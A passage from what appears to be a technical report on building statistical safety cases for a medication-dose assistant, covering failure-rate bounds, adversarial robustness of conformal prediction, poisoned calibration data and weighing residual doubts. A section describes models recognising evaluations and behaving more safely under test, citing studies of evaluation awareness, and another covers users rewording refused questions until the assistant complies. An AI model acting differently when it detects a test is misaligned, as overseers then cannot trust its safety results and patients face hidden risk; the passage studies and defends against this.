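Suppose the company freezes its version, draws new questions from patients and grades every answer accurately. It then has a sound limit of 0.77%, but only on average over questions that arrive by chance. Someone who wants a dangerous answer chooses questions deliberately, as in D10 on the dose assistant's list, "users reword refused questions until the assistant complies". D11 is the concern that the assistant answers more cautiously when a question looks like a test, in which case the difference between test and use comes from the system rather than its users.

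### From one try to a hundred

Suppose a user would settle for any dangerous answer and simply keeps asking ordinary questions. If each answer is dangerous with probability 0.77%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in 100 tries is

1 − 0.9923¹⁰⁰ ≈ 54%.

This user has no skill, but an opponent who learns which kinds of question cause failures succeeds more often. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical opponent who has raised the chance per try to 5% this way.

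| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (the rate in the sample) | 5% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.77% (the upper limit) | 7% | 54% | 95% |
| 5% (a skilled opponent) | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any dangerous answer in 100 ordinary tries at 1%, the company would need a rate of about 0.01% per try. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence would take 29,808 marked answers, none of them dangerous.

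Even that would not cover an opponent who finds one question that reliably draws a dangerous answer, because that person can repeat it and pass it on. The question may be so odd that no patient would ask it, so a random sample of patients' questions will not contain it. The distance d used for distribution shift is then close to 100% between the opponent's questions and the patients' questions, which makes a limit of 0.77% + d useless.

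An average claim is about the share of failures among cases from some source, while a worst-case claim is about every input in a stated set, so one failure refutes it. The experts found 15 dangerous answers, so the claim that the assistant never gives one is false. Any worst-case claim the company makes has to cover a smaller set of inputs.

### Raising the threshold for altered inputs

Research on conformal prediction usually takes that set to be all small alterations of an ordinary input. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, first measured how much such alterations reduce coverage. They calibrated ordinary prediction sets to 90% coverage on three collections of photographs, then used an attack program to alter each test image slightly. Coverage fell to 27%, 29% and 38%. In the two collections of small images, each image consists of 3,072 numbers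 between 0 and 1, and the permitted change, if spread evenly, was about 0.002 per number.

Their remedy limits how far an alteration can move the score, then raises the threshold by that amount:

1. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, compute the score for each noisy copy, and average the results. The average changes slowly, because two nearly identical images produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies.
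2. Apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, to the average. An alteration of total size δ can now raise the score by at most δ/σ.
3. Compute the usual threshold Q from the smoothed scores of unaltered calibration images.
4. For a new image, return every label whose smoothed score is at most Q + δ/σ.

The correct label's score on the unaltered image is at most Q with probability at least 90%. When it is, the label's score on the altered image is at most Q + δ/σ, so the label stays in the set. This holds for any attack program, including those not yet written, as long as the alteration is no larger than δ.

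The price is larger sets. Gendler and her colleagues usually set σ to twice δ, which raises the threshold by 0.5 on the transformed scale. Suppose the threshold was an average score of 0.70, where the score is one minus the model's probability for a label. Raising it by 0.5 gives

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.70) + 0.5) ≈ 0.85.

A label now needs an average probability of only 15% to enter the set, down from 30%. The model also has to train on noisy images, or the sets become very large, and this training makes it less accurate. Smoothing without lowering the required probability gave coverage of 87% to 88% under attack, close to the target but with no guarantee of reaching it.

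### A theorem about a different quantity

The theorem applies to the exact average over all possible noise, which nobody can compute for a large model. The program instead averaged 256 noisy copies, or 64 for the largest images. Gendler and her colleagues left a bound on the resulting error to future work.

In *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), two of whom had worked on the original method, argued that without such a bound the guarantee is invalid in practice. The theorem is true and the method had done well in experiments, but the theorem does not support a claim about the sets that the program returns. Their objection is an undercutting defeater, because those sets may still have had 90% coverage.

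Bounding the error for each calibration image separately does not solve the problem, because the threshold depends on all the images at once. If each of 10,000 bounds holds with probability 99.9%, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

Yan and his co-authors instead made the average of 256 copies the official score. Every image gets its own fresh noise, so the scores remain exchangeable and calibration needs no error bound. The proof then has to connect the score of the altered image to the score of the unaltered one. It does this through the two exact averages, with an allowance for error at each end:

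b = √[ln(1/β) / (2N)],

where N is the number of noisy copies and β is the chance that one allowance is too small. With N = 256 and β = 0.001, b is about 0.116. The method also calibrates for 90.2% instead of 90%, to cover the two chances of 0.1%.

In the example, the first allowance raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.816, the shift of 0.5 raises it to 0.919, and the second allowance raises it to 1.035. No score can exceed 1, so every label enters the set. In the experiments, the corrected method likewise returned all 10 labels on the first collection, all 100 on the second and all 1,000 on the third. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) also reports that the corrected method often produces such trivial sets.

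Yan and colleagues then reshaped the scores so that raising the threshold adds fewer labels, and on the second collection they also retrained the model. The average set size fell to 2.3, 18.3 and 59.1 labels. Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 reduced the first average to 1.8 but took 16 times as much computation.

Even if the dose company never uses the method, a safety case that cites a theorem should include the side-claim that the program computes the quantity in the theorem, with the code as evidence. Good results against one attack program do not support that side-claim.

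### Cheaper guarantees

Later work has concentrated on cost. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, extend this approach. If noisy copies of unaltered inputs miss the right label rarely enough, noisy copies of altered inputs cannot miss it more than 10% of the time. With δ/σ = 0.5, "rarely enough" means

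Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.10) − 0.5) ≈ 3.7%.

A team with 1,000 calibration cases would therefore use the 964th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 901st.

Zargarbashi and colleagues apply the idea to robustness certificates, which guarantee that no alteration up to a given size will change a model's prediction for a particular input. The standard method runs the model about 2,000 times per input, and it certified 70% of images in their main test. A substitute calibrated on held-out images needed only 50 runs to choose the label and one for the check, and it approved 56%. When the standard method rechecked the images that the substitute had rejected, the two methods together approved 72%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

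The substitute has a weaker guarantee, which allows it, up to 5% of the time on average, to approve an altered input whose prediction has changed. In the test, this happened 2.3% of the time. The company could choose a stricter limit than 5%, but the guarantee would still be an average over inputs.

The conformal guarantees have the same limitation. They cover the worst possible alteration of a question drawn by chance, but not an opponent who first picks an unusual question and then alters it. The computationally demanding certificate does cover a question that an opponent picked, but it guarantees only that altering the question will not change the answer, even if the original answer was dangerous.

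### Poisoned calibration data

An opponent may also interfere earlier, by tampering with the calibration data. Someone who can change 50 of 1,000 conformal scores does the most damage by making the 50 highest the lowest. The 901st smallest score in the altered file is then the 851st smallest of the true scores, and average coverage falls from 90% to 85%. If the company knows that at most 50 records are suspect, it can keep 90% coverage by calibrating for 95%, as it would for wrong marks.

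*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) gives guarantees against altered calibration inputs and labels by bounding how far the alterations could have moved the scores. Like the stricter target, these guarantees require a limit on what the adversary could change.

With the count of dangerous answers, the company can tolerate five records changed from "dangerous" to "safe", the same number of errors it can tolerate from careless experts. Deliberate changes are harder to limit, because a person who can change five records can usually change fifty. If an outsider copies the marks on the day the experts finish, the copy will reveal every later change, but it will not reveal false marks made by a dishonest expert.

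If the company samples questions from its own logs, someone can distort the result without access to the file. Suppose the true rate of dangerous answers to patients' questions is 1%, and an automated script sends the assistant as many easy questions as the patients send real ones. The rate in the log falls to 0.5%, the experts find about 15 dangerous answers in 3,000, and the claim passes even though the marks are correct and the draw is random. The company should look for accounts with unusual volumes of questions before it draws the sample, and its plan should set the rule for excluding them.

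### What a bounded alteration leaves out

All these guarantees depend on a threat model, a statement of what the opponent can do. For images, it is usually a limit on the total change to the pixels. For text, Zargarbashi and colleagues give the example of an opponent who can insert or delete a limited number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. They point out that the defender has to reason backwards, so if the opponent can insert tokens, the defender must consider every original question that could be recovered by deleting some.

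The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a question's meaning has changed. "My child weighs 12 kilograms" and "my child weighs 21 kilograms" are almost identical as text, but the right dose is different, so a system guaranteed to give the same answer to both would be wrong at least once. Asking the same question in another language changes every token, but the right answer stays the same. A limit on changed tokens small enough to exclude the change in weight also excludes most of the rewording in D10.

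The usual threat model also covers only one input at a time, but an opponent can hold a long conversation with the assistant. If the assistant reads web pages, the opponent can put text on a page it is likely to open. Testers cannot try every possibility. A 20-word question with ten acceptable substitutes for each word has more than a million variants that differ from it in exactly three words.

Zargarbashi and colleagues note that many proposed defences seemed to work in fixed tests and then failed against stronger or adaptive attackers. A test by skilled people who are allowed to adjust their approach is therefore better evidence than a list of known bad questions, but it still does not show what share of attackers would succeed. If the company drew 59 attackers at random from everyone who might attack the assistant, and all of them failed, it could say with 95% confidence that at most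 5% of such people would succeed. But nobody can draw that sample, and the population will change as attackers read about earlier failures.

The company can state what the testers tried, how long they had and what they found. It can also limit the number of tries. At 0.77% per try, someone limited to ten questions a day per account has a 7% chance of getting a dangerous answer each day from one account, but a determined person will come back the next day or open more accounts. The 1% claim should cover only users who are not trying to provoke a dangerous answer.

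### Systems that recognise a test

If the assistant can tell test questions from real ones, the two are no longer exchangeable. Even if the test questions are ordinary, the assistant may recognize them because 3,000 arrive in one night with no follow-up. The limit is wrong if the assistant then answers test questions differently from real ones, but recognition alone does not make it wrong.

If the assistant recognises 80% of the test questions and always answers those safely, the 15 dangerous answers all came from the 600 questions it did not recognise, and patients would face a rate of 2.5%. The claim fails once the assistant recognises about 23% of the test questions, the same share as for leaked questions. A test can also overstate the danger, because a model may behave worse when it infers that its actions have no consequences.

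*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether language models can tell tests from real use. The study gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and asked, in several ways, which kind each was. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each developer's family the newest model scored highest.

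The researchers asked the models directly, so they treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The measurement also has defeaters: the identity of the model that wrote the real conversations accounted for 11% of the variation in the scores, and questions chosen to suit one model worked worse on others.

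Some models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and her colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% over its training. They also cite Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found similar reasoning in OpenAI's o3 after training aimed only at capability. Neither result shows how much the models' behaviour changed, but both suggest that a developer can create the problem unintentionally.

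Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that in six open models, a simple classifier on the model's internal signals could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and how test-like a prompt looked in the internal signals barely predicted whether the model mentioned a test. The classifier may have picked up differences in style between benchmark questions and chat, so the result does not prove that the models believed they were under test. But it does show that reading a model's output is a poor way to rule that out.

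Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model frequently mentioned that it was being tested, which would have made the results unreliable.

### Evidence that could reduce the doubt

One check compares how often a model mentions tests during the evaluation and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this check for Beam, a language model that mentioned tests about as often on most safety tests as on real prompts. The exception was a test of attempts to get around its safeguards. The report warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. A higher rate during the evaluation is a reason to distrust the evaluation, but an equal rate is only weak evidence that the model was unaware of the test.

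The company can check directly whether answers differ under test by sending comparable questions in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. To detect a rise from 0.5% to 1% four times in five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would need about 3,700 marked answers in each form. The comparison works only if the second form convincingly resembles ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the surroundings. Clues in the task may be unavoidable when testing for dangers that arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to models. The dose company's task is easier because its claim is about questions that patients really ask, and it can change the surroundings.

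Li and her colleagues cite several experiments in which suppressing or strengthening a model's internal signal for "this is a test" changed safety-relevant behaviour. If the dose company has access to its model's internal signals, it could suppress this one and repeat the 3,000 questions. A clear rise in dangerous answers would confirm D11. No rise would be weaker evidence against D11, since the company may have suppressed the wrong signal. Strong interference can also make a model return empty answers, which are never dangerous, so the company has to count them separately.

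Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. It then compares the rate of bad replies with the rate after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the new models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in replays as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

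The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a fault that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and his colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, especially in the tools available to the model. They also preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each rate stays the same from one model to the next, but the results did not support it. The dose claim has room for an error of only a factor of 1.3, so a replay could reveal a large change in behaviour but could not support the 1% figure.

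The most direct evidence comes from real use. The pilot with patients that deals with D8, the doubt about pharmacists' questions, can provide it if the company samples answers only after the assistant has given them. The assistant then has no separate test to recognise, and the sampled answers are exchangeable with the rest of the pilot's answers. A pharmacist can check each answer before the patient sees it, provided that nothing in the assistant's input reveals the check. The company still has to show that the assistant behaves the same way in the pilot as in the later service, which it may not do if its instructions contain the word "pilot".

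## Judging whether a defeater is eliminated, bounded or residual

A pilot with patients can answer the doubt that only pharmacists asked the marked questions, but it gives no information about what patients will ask next year. Re-marking a random sample of answers puts an upper bound on how many dangerous ones the experts missed, but doesn't show that they missed none. If a safety case describes all these doubts as "addressed", the reader cannot tell which could still make the 1% claim false.

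### Three verdicts

The company can put each defeater through the same steps:

1. Write down how large the fault would have to be to push the limit past 1%. For missed dangerous answers, the figure is six.
2. Ask whether design or evidence shows that the defeater cannot apply. If so, the company has eliminated it, and the limit stays at 0.77%.
3. If not, ask whether evidence limits the size of the fault. If so, widen the limit to cover the largest size that the evidence allows. The defeater is then bounded, and the claim holds only if the wider limit is still at most 1%.
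4. If neither works, the defeater is residual, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it and write down why.

A defeater that turns out to be true must be addressed before it can be judged eliminated, bounded or residual. Goodenough and colleagues see only two ways to do this, fixing the system or changing the claim. For example, if a system sometimes fails in the cold, the engineers can repair it, or they can tell users not to run it below freezing and claim reliability only above that temperature.

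A doubt that nobody has investigated has no verdict, and the claim above it stays unsupported. Barrett and colleagues treat a doubt the same way if somebody investigated it without reaching a result. A doubt is therefore residual only if a named person decides that it is, not because work on it is unfinished.

Goodenough and his co-authors define eliminating a defeater as arguing that it is false, but their definition doesn't specify how strong the argument must be. Diemert and colleagues prefer the word "resolve", because engineers often cannot remove a doubt completely. In their example of a sorting program, inspecting and testing the code gives moderate confidence that it has no defects, and only a formal proof raises that confidence to high.

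A similar distinction is useful for a statistical bound. An argument eliminates a defeater if it covers every case in which the fault could occur and would catch the fault there. A computer can compare all 4,498,500 pairs among the 3,000 marked questions, so it can eliminate the doubt about exact copies. It may miss some reworded copies, so the doubt about those is at best bounded. Having a second panel re-mark a random sample can also only bound the doubt about marking errors, even if the panel finds none.

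Barrett and colleagues leave open whether eliminating a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. For a calibrated bound, elimination only restores confidence. The calculation of 0.77% already rests on the assumption that the defeater does not apply, so a company that eliminates every defeater on its list still has a limit of 0.77%.

### What a passed check rules out

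The assumptions behind the limit are about a whole source of questions, including questions nobody has asked yet. The company can show that something has changed by finding one question that could not have come from that source, but it cannot prove that nothing has changed, however many familiar questions it collects. A check that finds no violation of the assumptions rules out only violations large enough that the check would probably have found them. A check's power is its chance of detecting a violation of a given size.

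Suppose the company runs a pilot to find out whether patients ask new kinds of question. In the worst case, in which the assistant always errs on such questions, the limit reaches 1% when they make up 0.23% of use. A random sample of n questions from the pilot contains none of them with probability 0.9977ⁿ. To make that chance at most 5%, the company needs

0.9977ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9977 ≈ 1,301.

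If about 1,300 deployment cases contain no new kind of question, the company can say with 95% confidence that new kinds make up less than 0.23% of use. If they made up exactly that share, a pilot with only 300 questions would miss them about half the time. At the same confidence, a pilot of that size that found none would rule out only shares above 0.99%, which leaves a worst-case limit of about 1.8%.

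Kinds of question that are less dangerous have to be more common before they matter, so they are easier to find.

| Dangerous answers among the new kind | Share of use at which the limit reaches 1% | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.23% | about 1,300 |
| 50% | 0.47% | about 640 |
| 10% | 2.5% | about 120 |
| 5% | 5.5% | about 50 |

The company does not know beforehand which row applies, so it has to plan for the first.

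The figure of 1,300 is also right only if reviewers recognise a new kind of question when it appears. If they recognise only half, they need about 2,600 cases. If the change is invisible in the question, as with the stronger syrup, no number of cases is enough. Reviewers can also mistake a topic for a change when it could have come up in the original sample but happened not to. The binomial limit already covers such topics.

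If the company again splits the 5% chance of error, this time between the limit and the pilot, the limit becomes 0.82%, which leaves less room for new kinds of question, and the pilot needs about 2,100 cases.

Good's measure, which Assurance 2.0 uses to weigh evidence, is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and shows how strongly a passed check supports a claim. A clean result from 1,301 cases is 20 times as probable if there are no new kinds of question as if they make up 0.23% of use, so the ratio is 20. For 300 cases the ratio is only 2. If a check could never detect the fault, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so passing the check is not evidence.

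Some defeaters concern a fact that the company can look up. If the model's files on the server are identical to those the experts tested, then the tested version is the one on sale, at least on the day of the comparison.

### Accepting a doubt

Assurance 2.0 has three responses to a defeater (refute, repair or accept). Bounding is a kind of repair, because it replaces "at most 0.77%" with a weaker claim that allows for the fault.

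Bloomfield and Rushby allow a developer to accept a doubt only if its risk (likelihood multiplied by consequences) is insignificant. Their example is a system designed to survive two faults, where experience suggests that two is enough but a third could always occur. The developer could write "there will be no more than two faults" as an assumption, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to record the problem openly as an unresolved defeater.

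Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the paradox that a case becomes convincing partly by ignoring the doubts that remain, since an accepted defeater counts as false. They defend this by requiring experts to grade each doubt first.

| Grade | Meaning | What the developer must do | Example from the dose case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt poses a risk above the threshold of concern | Eliminate or mitigate it, since it cannot be residual | Patients' questions may change in ways nobody has limited |
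| Minor | One such doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Accept it and limit the number | An expert marked a batch of 40 answers at the end of a long shift |
| Negligible | Even many such doubts together stay below the threshold | Accept it | Some marks lack a time of day |

The limit on minor doubts is needed because they can add up. In static analysis, for example, a program examines code without running it and people review the alarms it raises. Each alarm that a reviewer wrongly dismisses may hide a bug that rarely matters, but together the bugs could cause failures unacceptably often. Bloomfield and Rushby write of such doubts that "10 might be acceptable, but not 100". In their similar example of self-driving cars, a single misread frame between two correct ones may have no consequences, but many rare reasons for misreading a scene can together make the vision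 system fail often.

The dose claim has enough margin for five minor doubts if each could mean one missed dangerous answer. With a sixth, the claim could fail.

A developer must not leave unresolved a suspicion that a step in the argument is wrong, whatever the suspicion's grade. For example, if a reviewer suspects that the developer has applied the binomial formula to data it does not fit, the developer has to investigate.

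### When nobody knows the likelihood

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that experts can estimate the risk for some doubts, such as how many sensors might fail, but not for others. For many doubts about statistical evidence, the company doesn't know how likely the problem is. It knows roughly what harm a wrong dose can do, but not how likely patients' questions are to change by next year.

Barrett and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tried this method on a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the case relied on monitoring to detect them within a day of appearing. The residual doubt was whether monitoring would be fast enough. To grade it, experts would have had to estimate the likelihood and damage of attacks nobody had thought of, and Barrett and colleagues found no procedure in Assurance 2.0 for doing so. They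 suggest relying more on resilience, and propose a new category, "contextual doubt", for outside factors that the developer does not control. The category may help people notice such doubts but does not make them easier to grade.

For a statistical bound, the company can compare the size of fault that would break the claim with the sizes measured in similar situations. If the measured faults are all much smaller, it is reasonable to grade the doubt as minor. The dose claim holds only if the error rate rises by no more than a factor of 1.3. On the repeated ImageNet collection, the error rate roughly tripled. That result came from a different kind of system, but it gives no support for treating a rise above 1.3 as unlikely. By this test, the doubt about future questions (D9) is significant, and the company may not simply accept it.

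The company therefore has to change the assistant or its claim. It can make the assistant refuse questions about untested medicines, and it can limit its claim of a rate of at most 1% to the next six months. The right answers could still change within those six months, and the likelihood of that is unknown, but the company can limit the consequences by having the experts mark fresh samples regularly. Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions a month and a change raises the rate of dangerous answers from 0.77% to 3%. If the experts mark a sample every month and detect the change in the first sample after it, patients will have received up to 223 additional dangerous answers by then. With weekly marking, they will have received up to about 50.

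Whether 50 is tolerable is a judgement about harm, not statistics. Bloomfield and Rushby leave the threshold to expert reviewers for now. The reviewers should set it before they see which doubts remain, because otherwise they can raise it until every remaining doubt falls within it.

### Verdicts on the five kinds

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list defeaters for a sensor that uses machine learning, with possible mitigations, in a set of argument templates for autonomous systems. They suggest comparing feature distributions when data may not represent the real world, and regular reassessment when data change over time. Both are sensible, but the list does not include how much doubt each mitigation removes. The templates also allow the assessor to judge qualitatively that the mitigated defeaters are no longer significant and leave confidence in the claim unchanged. For a calibrated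 bound, this is right only if the mitigation has eliminated the defeater, because if it has only limited the fault, the bound or the confidence in it has to change.

The table applies the three verdicts to the five kinds of defeater for the dose claim.

| Kind | Best eliminating evidence | Who can supply it | What can be bounded | What always remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A random sample from real use | The company and a pilot hospital | The share of new kinds of question, and changes in a known mix | Changes after the sample |
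| Label error | None for the truth itself, though a second panel can re-mark every answer | Experts who did not do the first marking | The number of dangerous answers missed | Mistakes that both panels share |
| Selection | Questions, marks and a record of every run, all in outside custody | An outside body | The effect of a known number of versions | Without custody, runs that nobody recorded |
| Leakage | Questions collected after the developer froze the version | The company or a reviewer | The share of old questions that leaked | Little for new questions, and unsearchable training data for old ones |
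| Adversarial inputs | A design that makes a dangerous answer impossible | The developer | The number of tries, and the effect of small alterations | Attacks that nobody has thought of |

If the company samples its answers from the pilot, distribution shift between the sample and the pilot is eliminated, because both have the same source by construction. Future distribution shift is a residual defeater, and the company has to keep the remaining doubt small through design and repeated marking.

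Label error is bounded at best, because the company can check an expert only against other experts. Re-marking all 2,985 passed answers would remove the sampling uncertainty, but not the mistakes that both panels share. Writing the majority rule into the claim makes the majority's mark right by definition, but the company still has to show that answers the majority approves do not harm patients, so the doubt moves to that higher-level claim.

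Selection can be eliminated because it concerns a limited number of past events that somebody may have recorded. With a complete log but no outside custody, the company can correct for the number of versions it tried. Without a reliable log, the doubt is residual, and its grade depends on the margin. A count of 15 dangerous answers would still support the claim after correcting for up to 26 versions fixed in advance, so a reviewer may reasonably call the doubt minor if the team had time to build only three. With 20 dangerous answers, a single hidden extra version would make the doubt significant.

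Leakage is the easiest kind of defeater to eliminate, although doing so is expensive. A frozen model cannot have trained on questions that patients asked after it was frozen, so no statistical test is needed to rule leakage out. If the company keeps its old marks instead, leakage can at best be bounded, and only for the training data that somebody can search.

Testing cannot eliminate adversarial inputs as a defeater, because the next attacker can try something that the testers did not. Design can eliminate part of the problem. For example, a filter that blocks every dose above an approved maximum stops the assistant from recommending an overdose, however the request is worded, provided that the filter reads the dose and the patient's weight correctly. If the 1% claim excludes users who try to provoke dangerous answers, the defeater no longer applies to that claim, but those users still exist,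 so the safety case needs a separate argument about them.

### Signs of false elimination

A verdict of "eliminated" is suspect if the check would have given the same result had the defeater been true. For example, a comparison of old and new questions that finds no problems does not eliminate the doubt that the right doses have changed. The company can measure how well a check detects a fault by planting examples of it. If it adds 20 reworded questions to the file and the comparison program finds all of them, it can be 95% confident that the program finds at least 86% of rewordings of that type.

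Another sign is an answer that repeats the assumption. If someone doubts that the sample resembles real use, a company might reply that it chose a representative group of pharmacists. Barrett and colleagues include this circularity in their checklist, giving the example of an evaluation cited as evidence that AI systems lack an ability, although its designers assumed this when they built it. Bloomfield and colleagues warn of a similar pattern in diagrams, where one defeater negates a claim, a second negates the first, and the argument is back where it began. To avoid this, the second defeater has to bring in a different concern or new evidence.

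Good evidence sometimes addresses only part of a defeater. In an example from the same paper, the claim is that a light works, and the defeater is that its bulb, switch or wiring may soon fail. The evidence shows that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but nobody has examined the switch or the wiring, so the defeater has not been eliminated. Similarly, the dose company would be wrong to declare leakage eliminated if it had searched the training data for the marked questions but had not checked whether developers had tuned the assistant on the marks.

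A mitigation may also have its own defeater. Refusing questions about new medicines works only if the assistant recognises that a medicine is new. If 2% of questions concern new medicines and the assistant fails to recognise 15% of these, then 0.3% of use still consists of untested answers, more than the 0.23% that the worst case allows. In an argument that it will snow in Vancouver, Diemert and colleagues instead mark two unresolved doubts as residual. One concerns their evidence that the wind will not change, and the other concerns their evidence that the storm will arrive.

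The software for Assurance 2.0 allows hasty verdicts. A developer who finds a full refutation tedious may leave it incomplete and manually mark the defeater as addressed, with a written explanation. *Defeater Cards* says a written rationale matters most when somebody dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can then check the reasoning. It also asks for the assumptions behind the judgement. For the refusal rule, the company would have to write down its assumption that the assistant recognises new medicines, and a reviewer could then ask how often the company had tested this.

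## Combining residual doubts with the statistical bound

The remaining doubts are about whether the 0.77% limit on the dose assistant's failure rate is right. A regulator needs to know both the limit and the doubts, which are easy to confuse. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that being 99.9% confident that a system has no critical faults is different from claiming that it works 99.9% of the time. Writers on assurance disagree about how to combine a failure limit with a level of confidence in it, and some think nobody should try yet.

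### From 95% confidence to a degree of belief

Because the 95% belongs to the procedure, a reviewer who wants a degree of belief about this assistant has to start from an opinion held before the test. Suppose for simplicity that the true rate is either 0.5% or just over 1%. The experts' count of 15 is about 104 times as probable at the lower rate. A reviewer who began with no preference should now give the higher rate a chance of 1 in 105, or about 1%. A reviewer who had seen many such assistants fail, and began 95% sure of the higher rate, should still give it

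19 / (19 + 104) ≈ 15%.

Both have seen the same 15 dangerous answers and the same limit, and neither has yet doubted the marks or the sample.

The 5% matches the belief of a reviewer who thinks, before seeing the results, that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After 15 dangerous answers in 3,000, this reviewer should give a 5% chance that the rate exceeds 0.77%. Few people would consider a rate of 60% as likely as 0.6%, so the calculations below use the 5% as a degree of doubt only by convention.

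### The sum of doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule for adding the other doubts. They call an argument deductive if the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. For a claim C:

1. Either the argument is deductive or it is not. The chance that C is false is therefore at most the chance that the argument is not deductive, plus the chance that it is deductive and C is still false.
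2. Software has already rejected any argument whose steps do not fit together, so this adds nothing.
3. A deductive argument with true premises has a true conclusion. In the remaining case C can be false only if some premise is false, either because a piece of evidence does not establish what the author took it to establish or because a reasoning step does not apply here.

The result is

P(C is false) ≤ doubt about deductiveness + doubt about evidence + doubt about reasoning steps.

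Their published derivation twice multiplies by a joint probability where a conditional one belongs, but the inequality is correct, as the three steps show.

The next table applies the rule to the dose claim. All its figures except the 5% are invented judgments, and a real company would have to defend its own.

| Doubt | Type | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The sample was lucky | Deductiveness, because a sample cannot guarantee anything about other questions | 5% |
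| Real use differs too much from the sample | Reasoning step | 2% |
| The experts missed too many dangerous answers | Evidence | 1% |
| Too many questions had leaked | Reasoning step | 0.5% |
| **Total** | | **8.5%** |

The company may then be at least 91.5% confident in its claim. The sum does not assume that the doubts are independent. If they were, the chance that at least one is justified would be

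1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 8.3%,

which is hardly different. The two methods separate when the doubts are larger and more numerous. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a claim rests on five subclaims and a side-claim, each held with 90% confidence. Multiplying gives 53% confidence in the claim, and adding the doubts gives 40%. They expect any good estimate to lie between the two, but a shared cause can put it outside. If one careless team was behind several of the doubts in the table, the true total could be as low as 5%, the largest single entry.

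"Too much" and "too many" in the table need definitions, because the doubts use up the same margin. Five missed answers alone would leave the limit below 1%, and so would a change in patients' questions that added 0.2 percentage points, but the two together would break the claim. The company therefore has to divide the margin before anyone estimates the chances. It might allow two missed answers, which raises the limit to 0.85%, and leave 0.15 percentage points for changes in use. The 1% in the table is then the chance that the experts missed more than two answers.

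Under this rule, a claim that rests on 256 pieces of evidence, each believed with 99% confidence, gets under 8% confidence if the confidences are multiplied and zero if the doubts are added. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) concede that deleting a branch of an argument raises the calculated confidence. They reply that, unless the branch was redundant, the step above it is no longer deductive, so the doubt should reappear there. In the dose example, a company that deleted the leakage row would have a total of 8%, but nothing in its argument would then rule out leakage. The calculation cannot detect this, so a person has to. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values "carry little significance" and recommend the method for comparing different arguments about the same system.

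### The conservative failure probability

A regulator may want one number for the chance that the next answer is dangerous. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the most pessimistic answer in 2011. Suppose that someone believes, with doubt x, that a system's failure rate is at most y, and is willing to say nothing more. The worst distribution of belief that fits this statement puts the whole of 1 − x at the rate y and the whole of x at a rate of 100%. The chance of failure is then

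(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

For a limit of 1% held with 5% doubt, this is 5.95%, or about 6%. With 8.5% doubt it is about 9.4%.

Such a figure is the average of a belief that puts most of its weight on an error rate of 1% and a small part on 100%, and the small part contributes most of the average. It is not an estimate of the assistant's error rate. Marking more answers reduces only the sampling doubt. The other 3.5% of doubt remains, so the result stays above 3.5% even if the experts mark a million answers and find none dangerous.

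The company can reduce the sampling doubt by choosing a higher limit. The same 15 answers also support a limit of 1% with a doubt of only 0.19%. If sampling were the only doubt, this would give a conservative figure of about 1.2%, and the best limit, near 1.1%, would give about 1.13%. But a limit of 1% leaves no margin for missed answers or changes in use, so the doubts about both would grow.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a related point in *Probing the Improbable*, about arguments that some catastrophe, such as a disaster caused by a particle collider, is extremely unlikely. If A means that the argument is right and X is the event, then

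P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

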